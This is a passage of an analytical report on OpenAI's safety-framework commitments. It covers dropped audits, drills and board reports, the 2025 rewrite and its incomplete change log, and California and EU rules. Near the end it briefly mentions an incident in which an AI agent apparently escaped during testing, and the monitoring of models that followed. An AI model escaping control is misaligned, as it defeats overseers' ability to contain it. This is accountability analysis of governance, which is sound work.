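OpenAI also published three broader accounts of its safety work, where readers might expect it to discuss its conduct. It wrote the first two for international AI summits. In the third, the April 2025 transparency report, it answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Paris, 7 February 2025 | OECD, 15 April 2025 |
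|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | The medium limit for releases; no ratings by category | A "dynamic Scorecard" with scores before and after mitigations; no ratings | "Structured scorecards" at various stages; links to system cards |
| Audits | Pilots of "third party assurance"; no audit of the scorecard | External testing; no audit of the scorecard | Yearly outside audit of security; no audit of the scorecard |
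| Safety drills | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reports to the board | Board oversight of decisions; no monthly report | Committee oversight of major releases; no monthly report | Committee oversight and board-level reporting on security risks; no monthly report |

The Seoul update doesn't mention drills, but that means little because the first one wasn't due for another seven months. In the same update, OpenAI wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches" as it moved towards its next frontier model. It published this eight days after releasing GPT-4o, without mentioning that its staff had just squeezed that model's tests into a single week.

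By the time of the Paris update, the deadline for the first drill had passed and about thirteen monthly reports had come due. In the update, OpenAI described its structure for upholding procedural commitments, including the board committee's power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But it didn't go through the commitments or give a date for any completed drill, audit or monthly report.

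OpenAI also announced in the Paris update that it was revising the framework, and told readers to expect "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". Nine weeks later, the new version dropped the promises of monthly reports and audits and no longer required drills. The phrase "and more" could cover these changes, but the update gave no indication of them.

Under the eighth Seoul commitment, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their adherence to their own safety frameworks. A company can satisfy this by saying that no outsider does. In its Paris update on its progress on the summit commitments, OpenAI described outside testing of its models in some detail but didn't say whether any outsider checked its adherence to its framework.

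The OECD report is harder to interpret because OpenAI submitted it on the day it changed frameworks. The report appeared at 21:25 GMT, hours after the new framework. In it, OpenAI described classifying risks "in a scorecard" and testing for model autonomy, as under the beta framework. In the scorecard answer, it also used the new framework's rule that models with a high capability score need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Asked when it updated its policies, OpenAI answered that it "regularly iterates" on them, but didn't mention that it had replaced its main safety policy that day.

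OpenAI also answered a question on the questionnaire about how it trained staff in its risk procedures. It listed training for new employees, yearly refreshers and written guidance. Elsewhere it reported that an outside firm, SpecterOps, simulated attacks on its systems to improve detection and response. Such red-teaming is useful practice for the security team, but it is not a safety drill.

OpenAI reported running tabletop exercises on economic policy, but not on emergencies. In these "Economic Tabletop Exercises", policymakers in the United States, France, Brussels, the UK and India practised using AI to advance their economic goals. OpenAI evidently knew how to run tabletop exercises and was willing to publicise them, which slightly strengthens the suspicion that it had no safety drill to report. However, it might have preferred to keep a drill on catastrophic risks private.

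In the OECD report, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, had examined GPT-4o. It gave no figures for monthly reports or audits of its evaluations.

The promise to share public updates is best rated "kept". OpenAI published system cards and two summit updates while the beta framework was in force. The promise was easy to keep because it specified neither a schedule nor particular contents, and the public could learn little about OpenAI's other promises from its keeping this one.

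### The unnamed advisers

OpenAI has never published a full list of the SAG's members, and the 2025 framework names none of them. The public knows that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025 only because a spokesperson told Obsolete. OpenAI did name the directors on its Safety and Security Committee when it created the committee.

Without a list of the group's members, outsiders can't tell whether membership rotated, or how many members work on safety and how many on products. That balance could affect how readily the group recommends delaying a launch.

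There are good reasons to keep members anonymous. They might otherwise face harassment or lobbying over a controversial release, and some might speak less freely. OpenAI could withhold their names and still publish the number of members, their departments and how many changed each year.

### A missing account of compliance

OpenAI is not known to have published a promise-by-promise account of whether it followed the beta framework. The change log in the 2025 version lists changes to the text, not what the company did under the beta. The system cards cover individual models, and the three progress reports describe OpenAI's practices mainly in general terms.

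Such an account could be short. For the beta period, it might give:

- for each main model, how many checkpoints OpenAI tested and the ratio of effective compute between tests, without revealing the totals;
- how many monthly reports the Preparedness team sent, and who approved any change of interval;
- how often the SAG wanted audits, which auditors OpenAI approached and which results they checked;
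- the date of each safety drill, the general type of emergency, and whether leadership took part;
- how many SAG members changed at the yearly rotation;
- which promises OpenAI missed, and why.

Little of this information would help a competitor or an attacker. OpenAI could publish the date of a drill without describing the scenario, which might expose a weakness. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information when disclosing it would do disproportionate harm, but that exception would hardly cover the number of reports sent to the board.

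OpenAI's more serious worry might be that admitting a missed drill would bring bad headlines and perhaps lawsuits, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both. But vagueness also hurts OpenAI, because outsiders can't give it credit for work it did in private. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the GPT-4o scorecard suggests that at least some critics would accept an honest account of a delay.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it needs external accountability so that the public, governments and other companies "can trust in our adherence to this policy". But it doesn't promise to publish what it finds when it investigates possible violations.

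In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a yearly compliance assessment in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it doesn't promise to publish the assessment. For its European obligations, OpenAI also commits to drawing up a plan to fix any failure to follow the rules. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in the accompanying announcement that the Preparedness Framework still governs practices that go beyond the law, but the company has not promised an equivalent yearly check on whether it follows those practices.

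## How the promises were rewritten and what now enforces them

OpenAI had committed to a procedure for changing the beta framework. A proposed change needed a written case, with evidence for and against it. The case went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then to leadership, whose decision the board could reverse.

If OpenAI followed this rule in April 2025, it has documents setting out the arguments for and against dropping audits, monthly reports and drills. Staff should have been able to read them, with redactions. OpenAI is not known to have published any of them. Leadership could also have used its power to decide without the SAG. The verdict on this promise is "no public evidence".

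In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave four general reasons for the rewrite. Stronger models would need safeguards planned well ahead, faster releases called for tests it could run at scale, more companies were building frontier models and could learn from each other, and the field had gained experience. The need for faster testing might explain why OpenAI lost interest in audits and specially fine-tuned models, which take skilled work for each release, but OpenAI didn't make that connection.

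The rewrite also loosened the rule for future changes. The SAG still reviews proposals, leadership decides and the board can step in, but they no longer have to write down the evidence against a change.

### What the change log left out

The 2025 framework ends with a 12-item change log. The table compares that log with what happened to each of the beta's procedural promises.

| Promise | What the 2025 framework has instead | Result | In the change log? |
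|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | A Capabilities Report before each covered deployment | Weakened | In part (item 8) |
| Testing schedule | Tests before deployment; earlier ones only if forecasts justify them; no compute trigger | Weakened | No |
| Worst-case tests | Fine-tuning only where an attacker could do it | Weakened | No; item 6 promises "more detail" |
| Tests after mitigations | An assessment of each safeguard | Removed | Yes (item 9) |
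| Search for unknown dangers | Periodic reviews instead of a continual process | Weakened | No |
| Forecasts | Input to the SAG's longer-term advice | Weakened | No |
| Monthly report | Nothing | Removed | No |
| Rotation of advisers | One-year terms, with reappointment allowed | Kept | No change to list |
| Papers for the board | Directors can demand reports | Removed | No |
| Internal visibility | Summaries for staff who ask | Weakened | No |
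| Changes to the framework | SAG review, without a written case | Weakened | No |
| Emergency procedure | The same fast-track review | Kept | No change to list |
| Third-party audits | The SAG "may opt" for expert opinions | Removed | No |
| Outside access | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Weakened | No |
| Safety drills | Continuous red-teaming | Removed | Yes (item 10) |
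| Public updates | A list of what OpenAI will publish for major deployments | Kept, in a stronger form | No |

Three promises survived, eight became weaker and five disappeared. OpenAI plainly listed two of those 13 changes and partly listed a third.

OpenAI introduced the log with "Key changes include", so it didn't claim that the list was complete. It also left out two additions that reflect well on it, a clause on investigating violations and a promise to review the framework every year. A company trying to hide bad news would have had little reason to omit those. Most of the 12 items concern risk categories, thresholds and safeguards, so the omissions most likely happened because whoever compiled the log was focused on measuring and limiting risks and gave little thought to procedures.

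Readers of the log were still misled, because OpenAI listed that it was giving up drills but not that it was giving up audits. Item 12 is headed "Clarify the governance process", but in that part of the text the directors lost their right to receive papers without asking. OpenAI also did not list that leadership no longer has to consult the board when it appoints the SAG's members.

Some of the unlisted changes made the framework stricter. Under the first part of the beta's definition, a model was critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a much lower threshold. OpenAI's September 2026 explanation of Astra's critical rating closely follows the new wording. Under the old wording, OpenAI might have had to justify the rating with the other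 part of the definition, which covers models that can plan and carry out novel attacks from a single high-level goal.

Outside readers also found improvements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together and much more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it called the framework "totally inadequate", and complained that OpenAI hadn't said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

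Once OpenAI removed persuasion as a tracked category, the framework no longer required it to test for persuasion, report on it or assess safeguards against it. OpenAI listed this change and gave its reasons, mainly that the risks of persuasion don't meet its definition of severe harm and often need solutions from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many of these risks, but thought this did "not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed out that the beta framework's critical level for persuasion described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

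### Whether revising a promise breaks it

OpenAI has a good case that it was entitled to revise its promises. It called the framework a living document on the first page and included a rule for amending it, so readers could not reasonably have expected every clause to last. In February 2025 it again described the framework to governments as a "living document".

OpenAI was also right to drop some clauses. It now calls its old practice of rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards "flawed", and the compute trigger was a poor fit for reasoning models. If critics treated every such correction as a broken promise, companies would start promising less.

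The rewrite released OpenAI from future drills and monthly reports, but not from those already due, because changing a promise does not cancel obligations that came due before the change.

The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini are a harder case because OpenAI released them on 16 April 2025, one day after the rewrite, and reported their results under the new framework. But staff were already testing o3 while the beta was in force, which required tests during training and tests of fine-tuned versions. Releasing o3 after the rewrite didn't cancel those requirements, although it meant that readers judged the published results by the newer, looser rules.

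Normally the person who was promised something can release the other party from the promise. The public had no say in these changes, so OpenAI released itself. If it could do that at any time without consequences, it could withdraw each promise the day before it was due and never break one. The amendment rule was the main protection against this, because it required someone to write down the case against a change and gave the board a chance to stop it.

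So revising the framework was not in itself a breach. Leaving most of the withdrawn promises out of the change log was poor disclosure, but it didn't break the beta's amendment rule either, because OpenAI had only promised to explain changes internally.

### A text that requests but does not demand

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic criticism of the new wording. It uses affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to study what an object lets people do and under what conditions. Researchers have applied the theory to aeroplanes, social media and, more recently, policies.

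Coggins and colleagues sorted passages of the framework by how strongly they push someone towards an action or away from it:

- "Allow" is neutral.
- "Encourage" and "discourage" make an action easier or harder.
- "Request" asks for an action that the person can still avoid.
- "Demand" and "refuse" leave no way round.

They did this for leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They also compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from published research.

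They found that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of these risks and demands them for none. The chief executive can reject the SAG's recommendations or bypass the group, and OpenAI only requests that the SSC hold him to account. They used the label "refuse" only once, for the rule that the SAG cannot block a decision by leadership.

They also concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models if competitors do so. The relevant clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after another developer releases a high-risk or critical-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI's conditions require it to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause less permissive than the conclusion suggests, though OpenAI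 decides whether it has met them.

The method helps identify who can say no to whom, but it has weaknesses here. The researchers found no demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This reason applies to every voluntary policy, so it can't distinguish a strict one from a lax one. Many of the untested risks, such as environmental harm, fall outside a policy for disasters that kill thousands of people, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some other risks elsewhere.

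Part of their argument about oversight was out of date. They wrote that Sam Altman co-led the SSC, citing the May 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee by September 2024.

Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only the April 2025 text, left out other AI developers and did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with regulation. Because they didn't analyse the beta, they can't show that the rewrite made OpenAI's promises less binding. By their standards, the beta would probably also have contained few demands. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that outsiders "will" audit its results, but leadership had the final say on audits and drills. The rewrite mainly reduced the number of things OpenAI asked of itself.

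### Investigations and yearly reviews

OpenAI added two ways of enforcing the framework in 2025. Under the noncompliance clause, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's policy for raising concerns. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" these reports and possible violations it finds by other means, and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if they prove true.

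The beta had no such clause. An employee who notices a skipped test now has a way to report it. But OpenAI investigates itself, decides what response is proportional and doesn't promise to tell anyone the result. The SAG and the head of the safety organisation oversee adherence together, so a complaint that the SAG had failed in its job might end up with the SAG. The clause also covers only violations of "this policy", so an employee who discovered in May 2025 that nobody had ever held a safety drill would not have been reporting a violation of the text then in force.

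The other addition is a promise to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year to make sure it is still sufficient. The first review was due by 15 April 2026, but there is no known public account of one. OpenAI could have reviewed the framework privately and decided to change nothing, which the word "potentially" allows.

Later events suggest that any review was not very thorough. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with critical capability and that it expected to update the text "before reaching such a level with any model". In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September it rated Astra critical, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had therefore reached the critical level without making the update it expected. It had not promised that update,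 but checking on it would have been an obvious task for a yearly review.

Even a thorough review of this kind would have covered only whether the framework was adequate. The 2025 text doesn't require a compliance review.

### California and the European Union

Since the beta lapsed, lawmakers have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

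OpenAI responded to both with its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it uses as its official safety framework in California and as the public summary of its framework for the EU.

| Subject | SB 53, as enacted | EU code | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it | Companies must implement their framework and regularly assess whether they follow it | Legal and compliance reviews; a yearly assessment; a plan to fix any breach of the EU rules |
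| Outside assessment | Companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not commission an audit | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A response plan, with reports "within the required deadlines" |
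| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Record changes and reasons, and give regulators the new text | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

The greatest change, shown in the first row, is that SB 53 makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own published framework. California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nothing comparable applied to the beta, which had lapsed before the law existed.

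Neither regime fully replaces the audits that OpenAI promised in 2023. California's rules require disclosure, and a company can comply by reporting that outsiders played little part. The EU code goes further by making independent evaluation the normal practice for the riskiest models. It has an exception for a company that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This is similar to the condition in the beta's example scenarios, except that under the code the company must show evidence of its search. The code also mainly requires external testing rather than audits of the company's own results.

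OpenAI's "may solicit" sounds weaker than the European rule. The public document is only a summary of the company's EU framework, so the full version might contain firmer commitments. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the technical documentation under the code as material for EU officials to review, so the public may not see much of the evidence either.

### Which document the law protects

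OpenAI now has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, and it chose the second as its legal framework in California. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably harder to enforce. The Frontier Governance Framework does refer readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making for "additional detail" on governance. A reference for further reading is a weak basis for a penalty, though a regulator could argue that it makes the appendix part of the legal framework.

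Separating the two documents lets OpenAI experiment with stricter internal rules without turning every experiment into a legal liability, and it gives regulators a document organised around their requirements. But it also lets the company move its most demanding promises to the document that is easier to change.

The legal framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers incidents that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also includes "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, so a version of the persuasion category has returned. OpenAI says its approach to this risk is still exploratory and that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. It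 has set risk levels for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

One clause nearly restores the old scorecard's regular updates. For its most capable models under the EU rules, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on each model's risks. It will also update a report if further training, new uses or a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptable. The beta promised a "dynamic" scorecard but set no interval, so a six-monthly check is easier to verify in principle. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish each updated report in full, and it can skip an update if the model hasn't materially changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

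The rule for changes is better too. OpenAI must show material changes to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU code. It must then publish the changes and its reasons. If this rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to explain why it removed audits and monthly reports, assuming it considered their removal material. But the legal department oversees the process, and only senior officers and the SAG are named as people who may propose changes, whereas any team could under the beta.

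The yearly assessment is due within 12 months of each law taking effect. For California, that means by the start of January 2027.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework again. It cited rapid progress in its internal research, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra, and concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

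OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of urgency about preparing for similar advances at other companies. The changes could be a response to both the break-in and advances in AI. The break-in revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI ran its tests, but Astra would have raised the question of what to do with a critical model even if no agent had escaped.

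OpenAI did accept delays and extra computing for safety. Fortune described the August pause as the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. It also kept many research jobs involving Astra on hold until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI put these measures into effect before writing them into a new framework.

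A framework is supposed to settle in advance which safeguards a critical model needs. The 2025 version did not specify them, so OpenAI had to work them out while deciding which Astra work could continue. Some training and testing went ahead under the new controls, and outsiders have no earlier published standard for judging those decisions.

OpenAI is not known to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 28 September it wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it published an overview of how it manages frontier risk, but this is not a new framework. Its ratings for GPT-6.2, published the same month, still used the three tracked categories and two risk levels of the 2025 version.

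The documents published since May 2026 restore little of what OpenAI dropped:

| Lapsed procedure | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Announced since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of test results | Optional outside input; audits of security | A plan to "involve external organizations", with no stated role |
| Monthly report | No equivalent | No known equivalent |
| Safety drills | Written response plans | Deadlines for alerts and pauses, but no known promise to rehearse them |
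| Tests at every doubling of compute | Checks when a model or its risks may have changed materially | Smaller-scale runs and tests before the largest training run |
| Tests of versions fine-tuned for misuse | No specific requirement | No known equivalent |

Testing during training is the dropped promise that OpenAI has come closest to restoring. In August it held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. If OpenAI makes this a firm rule, it will be stronger than the beta's compute trigger, because staff will have to justify continuing as well as run a test. For now, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

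OpenAI could still restore audits, drills or a regular report in the next version of the Preparedness Framework. The Hugging Face incident gives it good reasons to consider all three, but it didn't mention any of them in its August announcement. Its current rules also don't require it to publish a complete list of changes, because the 30-day requirement covers only the Frontier Governance Framework. Readers will probably have to compare the old and new versions line by line, as they did in 2025.
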